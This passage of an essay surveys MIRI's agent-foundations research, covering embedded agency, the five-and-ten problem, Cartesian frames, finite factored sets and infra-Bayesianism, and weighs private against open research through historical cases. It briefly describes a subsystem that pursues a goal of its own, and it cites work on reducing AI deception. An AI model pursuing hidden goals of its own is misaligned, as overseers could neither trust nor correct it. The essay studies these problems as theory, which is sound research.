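- **Embedded world-models.** A Bayesian learner normally starts with the true world among its hypotheses and rules out the others. Emmy's mind is too small to hold even one complete hypothesis. Her beliefs can also change what they describe, as when someone maps an unfinished road and the builders, having seen the map, set out to prove it wrong.
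- **Robust delegation.** Emmy will learn, and may build successors more intelligent than herself. She needs to trust them with her goals without being able to predict what they will do. Tiling and the Löbian obstacle belong here.
- **Subsystem alignment.** Emmy's thinking consists of smaller processes, which may work against her or one another. If she searches through enough programs for one that scores well, she may select a program that pursues a goal of its own.

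Many of the difficulties with delegation come from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone tries hard to increase it. Quantilization is a partial remedy. Suppose that designers trust a set of ordinary actions, and that their measure overrates these actions by at most 0.1 points on average. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of these actions. Even if all the overrating is in that tenth, the expected error is at most 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 point. An agent that always takes the top-scoring action has no such protection. But the remedy can fail when a quantilizer itself delegates, because it has no particular reason to build successors that also quantilize.

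### The five-and-ten problem

The best-known puzzle in the text, which Benja Fallenstein had written about in 2013, concerns an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with, which is simply A. The agent searches for a proof of two statements of the form

A = 5 → U = x and A = 10 → U = y

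where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. This looks safe, since $5 is never worth more than $10. But let P be the statement

(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0)

1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent eventually finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. Then A and U are both 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. "A = 10" is false, and in standard logic a false statement implies anything, so the second half of P is true as well.
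4. The agent's formal system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, it also proves P.

An agent that searches long enough will therefore take the $5. It turns down the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, which is true only because it turns down the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The theorem that leads the agent to this worse choice is the same one that lets two FairBots cooperate.

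A better agent might look at proofs about both options, shortest first, and take whichever option looks better. It would take the $10 here. But in a world that is harder to predict, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does. Making the agent slightly unsure of its own behaviour doesn't reliably help either. If it almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, it expects going right to be disastrous because it imagines malfunctioning when it does.

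An agent could also occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results. This often works, but it fails when others respond to the agent's habits. For example, an agent might apply for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer could not foresee it, which would teach the agent that stealing is worthwhile. But if the agent then stole as a matter of policy, it would never get the job.

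A LessWrong reader asked whether a weaker logic, in which falsehoods do not imply everything, would help. Such a logic would block step 3, but the agent would still need another way to work out what would happen if it took the $10.

Updateless decision theory, which chooses a policy in advance, handles many problems of this kind but requires more foresight than an embedded agent has. In a card game from the same text, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, which costs her $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, she loses only 25 cents. So before she sees her card, she should commit to hiding it. But an agent can plan like this only for situations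 it can foresee, and Emmy will have to think of possibilities that never occurred to her earlier self.

### How readers received the text and what changed

LessWrong's editors promoted the text to the site's curated list. In the comments on the illustrated introduction, *Embedded Agents*, one reader called it the friendliest available explanation of MIRI's research, and another wrote that it was the first that made them feel they understood that research. Someone else asked what share of the alignment problem it covered. Garrabrant, who led the team, declined to estimate this in case readers took his answer as an official position. He said the problems were mostly ones MIRI had already been working on. MIRI had previously presented them as a list of things it wished it understood about aligning AI, and the new text presented them as parts of "a central mystery of the universe".

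Demski substantially expanded the text in August 2020. *Updates and additions to “Embedded Agency”* lists the changes, which include correcting a reversed formula and withdrawing a claim about the mildest form of Goodhart's law. For example, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will find that they play less well, on average, than their height suggested. The original text called a Bayesian estimate, which allows for this in advance, "the end of the story". In the revision, Demski points out that such estimates are often too hard to compute, and are trustworthy only if the true world is among the hypotheses. The text's own discussion of world-models had already called this second condition into question.

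The announcement credits the new material to Demski and does not mention any reader who had noticed either fault. Many people had praised the text as an explanation, but their praise is weak evidence that they had checked it.

### Cartesian frames

Decision theory needs some boundary between agent and environment, and Emmy's world has no built-in one. In 2020, Garrabrant posted a theory of Cartesian frames on the Alignment Forum, in which any such boundary is one of many ways to describe the same world. He then worked with two philosophers on a version for their discipline. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set of acts, a set of possible environments and a rule that gives the outcome of each combination. In its example, a driver chooses a road without knowing the weather, and each outcome has a number for how much she would like it.

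| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Before the driver discovers the country road, her frame has only the top two rows. A "morphism" connects the smaller frame to the larger one. It consists of a function g that translates acts forwards, from the smaller frame to the larger, and a function h that translates environments backwards. For every act a in the smaller frame and every environment f in the larger, the outcomes must agree:

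a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

where · and ⋆ are the outcome rules of the two frames. Here, for instance, driving by the sea in the rain is worth 1 in both.

These translations let the theory define what it means for one agent to be a part, or subagent, of another. A sales department is a subagent of its company. A driver who has promised not to take the country road is a subagent of her earlier self, who still had all three options. The paper suggests that this definition could help philosophers study when rational individuals form a rational group, because a group can have options that its members lack.

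The philosophical version also takes up a problem from the statistician Leonard Savage, who asked what guarantees that the best act in a simplified description of a decision is still the best in a more detailed one. The theory gives philosophers a way to move between the two descriptions. But in each frame the agent is still separate from its environment and chooses freely, so the theory does not explain how an agent like Emmy would find a suitable boundary.

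### Inferring the order of events from two bits

One reader of *Embedded Agency* was surprised that it did not cite Judea Pearl, whose methods can infer from statistics which variables influence others. Garrabrant's next theory, presented in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), builds on those methods. Pearl's reasoner is given a list of variables, whereas Garrabrant begins with only a set of possible worlds and asks how a reasoner could discover suitable variables.

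A factorization of a set of worlds is a group of variables, called factors, such that every combination of their values picks out exactly one world. The four two-bit strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 can be factored into the first bit and the second bit, or into the first bit and whether the two bits match. A four-element set has four factorizations, and an eight-element set has 1,681. Garrabrant was surprised to find the sequence of these counts missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and he added it in April 2021.

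The "history" of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. If the histories of two variables share no factors, the variables are statistically independent, whatever the probabilities of each factor's values. Garrabrant's main theorem extends this to conditional independence and proves the converse.

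Suppose that a reasoner observes two-bit strings with these frequencies:

| String | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 56% | 14% | 6% | 24% |

Let X be the first bit, Y the second bit and V whether they match. The bits match 80 percent of the time whether the first bit is 0 or 1, so V is independent of X. The reasoner can then infer that X comes before Y:

1. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in X's history is in the history of Y or of V.
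2. X and V are independent, so their histories have no factor in common. All of X's history must therefore lie in Y's.
3. Y and X together determine V, so by the same argument all of V's history lies in Y's too.
4. V is not constant, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in Y's history but not in X's, so X comes before Y.

Something set the first bit and then copied it to the second with 80 percent reliability. The data do not fit copying in the other direction, because the bits match 90 percent of the time when the second bit is 0 but only 63 percent when it is 1.

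The inference fails if an independence is a coincidence. If X and Y are two separate fair coins, then X, Y and V are pairwise independent, and the same argument would put each coin before the other. The reasoner then has to dismiss at least one of the independences as accidental, but cannot tell which from the frequencies.

Garrabrant also listed open questions, including whether any algorithm can always decide if a given order in time follows from a given set of independences. He conjectured that his main theorem extends to some infinite sets, and warned that some of the directions he proposed would very likely be dead ends.

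### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, concentrated on agents whose hypotheses do not include the true world. In August 2020 they began a series of forum posts on infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis may describe only part of the world. Someone may know, for example, that every second digit of a sequence is 0 but have no idea about the rest. A Bayesian must still assign probabilities to the other digits, while an infra-Bayesian can keep the whole set of probability distributions that agree with what is known. Philosophers and statisticians already used such sets, called credal sets.

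The agent then chooses the action with the best worst case. If h(x) is the set of distributions that a hypothesis allows after action x, and r is the reward, the agent looks for

max over x of [ min over P in h(x) of E_P(r) ]

Suppose one machine pays $1 with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9, and another pays $1 with a probability of exactly 0.5. In the worst case, the first pays 40 cents on average and the second pays 50 cents, so the agent uses the second.

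The theory suits a world that contains other agents. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some set H. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may not belong to H. So if Alice's strategy is in H, Bob's learning strategy may have to lie outside it, which would make Alice's assumption false. A partial hypothesis avoids this by leaving much of the other player's behaviour unspecified.

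Kosoy and Pathak study a learner that chooses repeatedly among options while an adversary picks any distribution the true hypothesis allows. Its regret is how much less it earns over T rounds than the worst-case value it could have secured by knowing the true hypothesis. Kosoy's earlier *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) describes a learner whose regret grows only as √T for a large class of such problems, but does not show that a computer could run it efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learner for one special case. Its regret also grows as √T, or about 1,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The simpler method they use to introduce the problem has regret that grows as T^(2/3), or about 10,000 over the same period. They also proved that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so those cases almost certainly have no efficient method.

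An agent with these guarantees can still earn less by being cautious. If the first machine in the example pays out 80 percent of the time, an agent that keeps using the second misses out on an average of 30 cents a round. Its regret is still zero, because regret compares its earnings only with what it could have been sure of getting.

Infra-Bayesianism has attracted more visible outside work than Garrabrant's two theories. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported that participants in MATS, a research mentoring programme, had worked on an infra-Bayesian account of haggling. Brittany Gelb wrote two introductions to the theory for the Alignment Forum in 2025. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites her introductions and the posts from 2020 alongside academic books on imprecise probability. Kosoy and Pathak found a closely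 related framework in academic learning theory, by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, in which a hypothesis gives a set of acceptable answers instead of one.

### MIRI closes its team

MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter*, dated 14 June, announced that the agent-foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, before deciding to part ways.

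MIRI had concluded that alignment research in general was going too slowly to prevent a disaster, and it was now trying to persuade governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. It did not say that anyone had found the team's theories to be wrong. It was also not short of money, as it expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

One commenter on the newsletter had drafted an open letter against the closure, but after talking to the team decided that the researchers would be better off on their own than in an organisation that had little hope for their work. Another asked why MIRI would not fund research on the problems that a halt would give people time to solve. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research, but its leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep funding it. He thought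 it was good that the work existed.

On 8 August Demski gave his own account in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. He had been out of a job for just over a month, and discussions about the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He planned to continue his work on tiling and invited small monthly donations. Readers immediately told him that the top level, $50 a month, was too low, and someone soon signed up for a new $500 level.

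Demski still thought that some research should be secret, but his time at MIRI had left him feeling "somewhat burned-out" about it. It had never been clear to him how a good secret result would lead to anything. He also believed that secret research progressed significantly more slowly because it lacked the feedback public research gets, though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. His view deserves attention because he had done both kinds of research, but he gave no examples comparing them. He intended to write more in public and had begun opening some of his research calls to anyone who wanted to listen.

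### How many people can check the work

The field has no institute of its own and now meets mainly at conferences. Iliad, which organises events on the mathematics of alignment, planned for about 35 people at Agent Foundations 2026, a five-day meeting at Carnegie Mellon University in March and the third in its series. Iliad announced its larger conference, in Berkeley in August, for 150 to 200 people. Participants there propose and lead their own sessions, and the conference series has proceedings with open review.

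The Berkeley conference announcement lists agent foundations as one of six topics. If the participants divided evenly among the topics, 25 to 33 would work on agent foundations. Many of these people probably attended both events, so the two together suggest a community of roughly 35 to 70 people.

Even these people do not all follow the same research. *Theory*, part of an online review of AI safety research, lists ten papers under agent foundations, six under Kosoy's programme and four under tiling. Dividing the community in the same proportions gives 10 to 21 people for Kosoy's programme and 7 to 14 for tiling, including the authors. These estimates are rough because places at the meetings were limited and some able readers never attend. In 2016 a referee made a similar guess about MIRI's theorem-prover project, that about 20 people in the world had the background to start on it.

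Far more people than the few dozen specialists could check the proofs. Any patient mathematician can follow the argument about two bits, for example. The specialists matter most for judging whether "history" is a good definition of time, or whether an agent should prepare for the worst case.

### Mathematics, science or neither

In *Agent foundations* (August 2025), Alex Altair, whose research group Dovetail studies the mathematics of AI agents, described the field as "not really math, not really science". The field studies something in the real world, but Altair works by reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and found it hard to imagine how experiments would be relevant. The model for this approach was computer science, where people designed the first fully general programming languages before anyone had built a computer that could run them.

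In a reply longer than the original post, an anonymous reader argued that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, a vast number of similar-looking models do not, and researchers can tell them apart only by observation. People remember the elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. The reader added that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory. Researchers can already study agents, namely humans and existing AI models, which are easy to test. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the reader saw no reason to trust it about more powerful systems.

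A defender listed ideas that had come largely from thought, including Einstein's work on simultaneity, information theory and Turing machines, and pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic answered that such theories succeeded because scientists later tested them. Altair explained that working without experiments did not mean losing all contact with reality. Altair constantly worried about whether assumptions were realistic, and would look for applications as soon as there was a theory with strong claims. After more than three years, there was still no such theory to test, and Altair said it might take a few more years.

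This is a reasonable description of early theoretical work, and mathematics can expose a bad idea without an experiment. The five-and-ten problem exposes a flaw in a natural way of making decisions, and Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results do the same for some models of learning. Such results can rule ideas out, but they do not show that a surviving definition describes any real agent, which was the critic's main concern. Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory for the same reason and asked for a testable prediction about current systems.

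Cole Wyeth predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at the kind of sequence prediction that Solomonoff induction idealises. An experiment appeared to confirm this, though he acknowledged that the connection with theory was still very loose.

Altair's post had also presented Alan Turing as studying computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters pointed out that Turing's theory answered a problem in pure mathematics and that his practical work came later. Altair had not been very confident of the claim and welcomed the correction. The correction weakens the comparison, because Altair, unlike Turing, is trying to solve a practical problem by theory alone.

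The critic had quoted Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, as a fellow sceptic about treating intelligence like physics. Ngo later wrote in the thread that he had changed his mind dramatically and now largely agreed with the position he used to criticise. The argument has continued in later posts, including Fernand0's sequence *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*. In one post in that sequence, Fernand0 dismisses the call for "empirical grounding" as a meaningless compromise.

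## Theoretical work done in private in other fields

When MIRI stopped publishing most of its results, it appealed to the history of science, arguing that people who were "solitary or geographically isolated" had often done the early work in a field and that clearer concepts regularly come from small communities. It named the physicist Michael Faraday and the Greek mathematician Archimedes as examples of people whose intuitions were ahead of the available mathematics. Both worked largely alone but sent their ideas to other people.

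### Faraday's papers and Archimedes' letter

In August 1831 Faraday discovered that a changing magnetic field produces an electric current, and the Royal Society heard his paper about it that November. He published *Experimental Researches in Electricity* as a series of papers that filled three volumes by 1855. James Clerk Maxwell, who turned Faraday's ideas into equations, later wrote that he had resolved to read no mathematics on electricity until he had read Faraday's papers through. Maxwell's first paper on the subject followed in 1855–56. Faraday's laboratory diary, the private record to which MIRI compared its rough work, did not appear in print until the 1930s.

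Faraday did keep one idea to himself. In March 1832 he left a sealed letter with the Royal Society, suggesting that magnetic action takes time to travel and spreads like ripples on water. The letter recorded when he had the idea without committing him to a guess he could not yet test. The society opened it in 1937, too late to help anyone. Maxwell instead credited a related speculation that Faraday had published in 1846.

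Solitary theorists have done good work. Maxwell stated his theory in 20 equations in 1865, and Oliver Heaviside, who worked mostly alone at home, reduced them to the familiar four in the 1880s. But Heaviside published in a weekly paper for electrical engineers, so his example supports working alone, not withholding results.

In *The Method*, a letter to the scholar Eratosthenes in Alexandria, Archimedes explained how he had found some of his best results. To find the volume of a sphere of radius r, he imagined cutting it into thin slices, along with a cone and a cylinder, each with height 2r and base radius 2r. The cone's point touches the top of the sphere.

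1. At a distance x from the top, the slice of the sphere has area π(2rx − x²) and the slice of the cone has area πx². Together they make 2πrx. The cylinder's slice has area 4πr².
2. On a balance that pivots at the top of the sphere, the first two slices, hung at distance 2r on one side, balance the cylinder's slice at distance x on the other, because 2πrx × 2r = 4πr² × x.
3. This is true of every set of slices, so the whole solids balance too. The cylinder has volume 8πr³ and its centre is at distance r, so the sphere and cone together have half that volume, 4πr³.
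4. The cone's volume is 8πr³/3, which leaves 4πr³/3 for the sphere.

Archimedes hoped that readers of his letter would use the method to find theorems that had not occurred to him, but the letter dropped out of circulation and few got the chance. In the thirteenth century someone scraped the ink off the surviving copy and reused the parchment for a prayer book. The loss was accidental, but it had the same effect as publishing a result without the reasoning behind it. Later mathematicians had his formal proof about the sphere, which does not show how he discovered the result, and in the seventeenth century John Wallis suspected him of hiding his method on purpose. The Danish scholar Johan Ludvig Heiberg recognised the text in 1906, more than two centuries after Newton and Leibniz had developed calculus without it.

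### Andrew Wiles and the gap of 1993

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a class of equations that number theorists had studied intensively. Andrew Wiles, a mathematician at Princeton, began working on the conjecture and told almost nobody except his wife. Simon Singh recounts in *Fermat's Last Theorem* (1997) that Wiles published older results a little at a time so that colleagues would not wonder what he was doing. He thought spectators would destroy his concentration.

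Wiles still followed other mathematicians' work while keeping his own private. In 1991 his former supervisor told him about a new method that Matthias Flach had developed from work by Victor Kolyvagin, and Wiles built the last part of his proof on it. In early 1993 he confided in a colleague, Nicholas Katz, and explained the argument to him in a graduate lecture course that served as cover. The students soon dropped out, but Katz stayed to the end and found no mistake.

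Wiles announced the proof on 23 June 1993, and six referees divided up the manuscript of about 200 pages. In August one of them, Katz, asked a question that Wiles could not answer. The Kolyvagin–Flach method was supposed to limit the size of a mathematical object, but Wiles had not shown that it worked in the case he needed. Katz had missed the gap earlier as a sympathetic listener, but he found it when he had to check every line, as a referee of MIRI's work did with Lemma 7 in 2016.

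The repair also took place mostly in private. Wiles acknowledged the problem publicly in December but did not release the manuscript, although some mathematicians wanted to see it. He brought in Richard Taylor, a former student, and in September 1994 realised that an approach he had abandoned years earlier would close the gap. The finished papers appeared in May 1995. Working in private let Wiles concentrate for seven years, but it also led him to announce an incomplete proof publicly and spend more than a year repairing it. He might have avoided some of this trouble by giving Katz a manuscript to referee in the spring.

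### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, asked whether this was necessary. A wartime report from Bell Telephone gave him the idea that the recipient could take part in the encryption, and by January 1970 he had shown that secure messages without a shared key were possible in principle. Neither he nor his colleagues could find a practical method.

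Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 with a background in number theory, heard about the problem and worked out a method in an evening. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers and publishes only their product, n. The sender turns a message M into the remainder when Mⁿ is divided by n. With n = 35, for example, the message 2 becomes 18. Anyone who knows that 35 is 5 × 7 can easily reverse this, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to find the two primes when they are hundreds of digits long.

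| | Inside GCHQ | In the open |
|---|---|---|
| The general idea | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| A method based on factoring | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 |
| A way to agree on a key | Williamson, 1974–76 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

GCHQ gained little from its head start. Malcolm Williamson delayed writing up his method because he had doubts about the whole theory, and the agency had made no significant use of the idea by the time outsiders rediscovered it. GCHQ revealed the work in December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

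Ellis is a better example for MIRI than Faraday or Archimedes, because he worked in secret and his main achievement was to ask a new question. But his story also shows that a closed group can lack the expertise it needs and miss related ideas. GCHQ's mathematicians had his question for almost four years before someone with the right background arrived. Their reports also didn't cover digital signatures, which let a recipient verify who sent a message and which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman included in their published version.

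Secrecy also limited how far anyone could test the method. It is easy to confirm that a recipient can decode a message, but nobody has proved that an eavesdropper can't, so confidence comes from capable people trying to break the system and failing. In 1977 the inventors of the open version challenged readers of *Scientific American* to factor a 129-digit number, and in 1994 a team with hundreds of volunteers succeeded. Users learned from such attempts how long their keys had to be.

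### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. These points determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's AI, Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes Alpöge's timeline, which begins with a result that Anthropic's rival OpenAI publicly announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. The private phase therefore lasted about six weeks.

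Alpöge released no readable paper, because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Instead he published about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. As Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, explains, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any such proof eight days earlier. Outsiders answered them within about a day:

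- **Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?** Experts had already examined it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Lean's shared library, Mathlib, more than a year before the proof.
- **Does the code compile?** Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules did so without errors on the day of release. Dozens of other people repeated this and got the same file.
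- **Does it prove that exact statement?** Two independent programs confirmed that it does.
- **Does it exploit a bug in the checker?** Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result on 21 November, but hardly anyone understood it. Experts could make no sense of the outline Alpöge had posted, and one told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

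Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another attempt on the same problem that day, a year earlier than planned. It was a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it privately for months. Torres notes that within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. This shows how quickly readers can now find faults in a long proof, though it isn't a fair comparison of private and public reading, because the draft was unfinished and Conrad may already have known of some of the problems.

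### Scientists cut off after 1914

These cases are famous because the work eventually succeeded, so they can't show how often private work fails. Larger studies of isolation avoid this problem. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines what happened when the First World War and a boycott that followed divided scientists into two camps. It combines censuses of the world's university scientists with publications in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930.

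The share of citations to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85 percent relative to citations to research from scientists' own country. Citations to the other camp's pre-war research did not fall disproportionately, which suggests that scientists did not know about the new work, rather than simply refusing to cite the enemy.

Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing scientists who had relied on leading foreign research, such as American biochemists, with scientists who had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent compared with the biologists'. The drop was largest among scientists of above-average productivity. Iaria and colleagues found that scientists who had relied on foreign work did not die in greater numbers, and the results did not change when they allowed for the war's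 different effects on each camp and field.

This is strong evidence that losing access to other people's results reduces output. It is weaker evidence about researchers who withhold their own results, because MIRI's staff, like Wiles, could still read everyone else's work. The biochemists were more like outsiders such as Alex Turner, who worried about duplicating insights that MIRI had not released. The size of the effect may also differ, since in the biochemists' case whole countries had lost touch with one another.

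A second study, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* by Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, looks at theoretical mathematics after the collapse of the Soviet Union, which suddenly released research that had been hidden from the West. In the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strong, researchers increased their citations of Soviet work disproportionately, and teams grew faster than elsewhere. Isolation had evidently not stopped Soviet mathematicians from producing work that others wanted. But they were a large community with their own seminars and journals, so they had many of the critics that an institute with 20 researchers lacks.

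### What a proof checker can replace

Wiles and Alpöge knew from the start what would count as success, because mathematicians had long agreed on the statements the two were trying to prove. Cocks had nearly as clear a target once Ellis had described it. In agent foundations, researchers are often still choosing the definitions. Dai could calculate what his first version of updateless decision theory would do with two copies of an agent, but there was no formal statement that a computer could have used to test whether the theory captured rational choice.

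Where a definition is settled, machines can now do much of what outside readers used to do. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reported that Claude had put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. With such a tool in 1993, Wiles could have found the gap in his proof without telling anyone about his work, though he would still have had to repair it. A checker would also have rejected the unjustified steps in MIRI's Lemma 7. Machine checking weakens one of the main arguments against closed circulation, that a small group will overlook mistakes in its proofs.

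But a proof checker would have accepted the first version of MIRI's theorem on probabilistic reflection, which was true as stated, though almost vacuous. Even a successful check can mislead people about what a group has proved. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not correspond to the written proof. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim people care about, and in a new theory this can be the hardest part.

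### Whether AI can judge relevance

A closed group could also ask an AI whether its problems are worth solving. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a similar kind of judgement in *TASTE*. They used Claude to generate proposals for AI safety research, then had experienced researchers score them, discuss their disagreements and revise the scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident, and a model has to pick the proposal they preferred in each pair.

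Human researchers would agree with these choices an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, or on about 55 of the 92 pairs. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about once in 25 attempts, so 92 pairs are too few to show that even the best model judged much better than chance.

AI does much better when someone has already decided how to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, such as deception, that public tests can measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar difference in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a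 leading scholar had published but mostly failed to choose better questions.

TASTE covers proposals for experiments, so it does not directly test judgement about pure theory. It also scores models on their agreement with existing researchers, many of whom already doubted that agent foundations was relevant. MIRI could usefully employ a model with a perfect score to predict what such researchers would think of a new idea, but not to show that they were right.

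Consulting several models would not provide several independent judgments either. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compared the research directions that models chose with those proposed in research papers. When the models' choices differed from the papers' proposals, the models sometimes agreed with one another, and they repeatedly favoured scaling up or generalising the existing work. An institute that asked five models about an unusual idea might therefore get five answers with the same bias.
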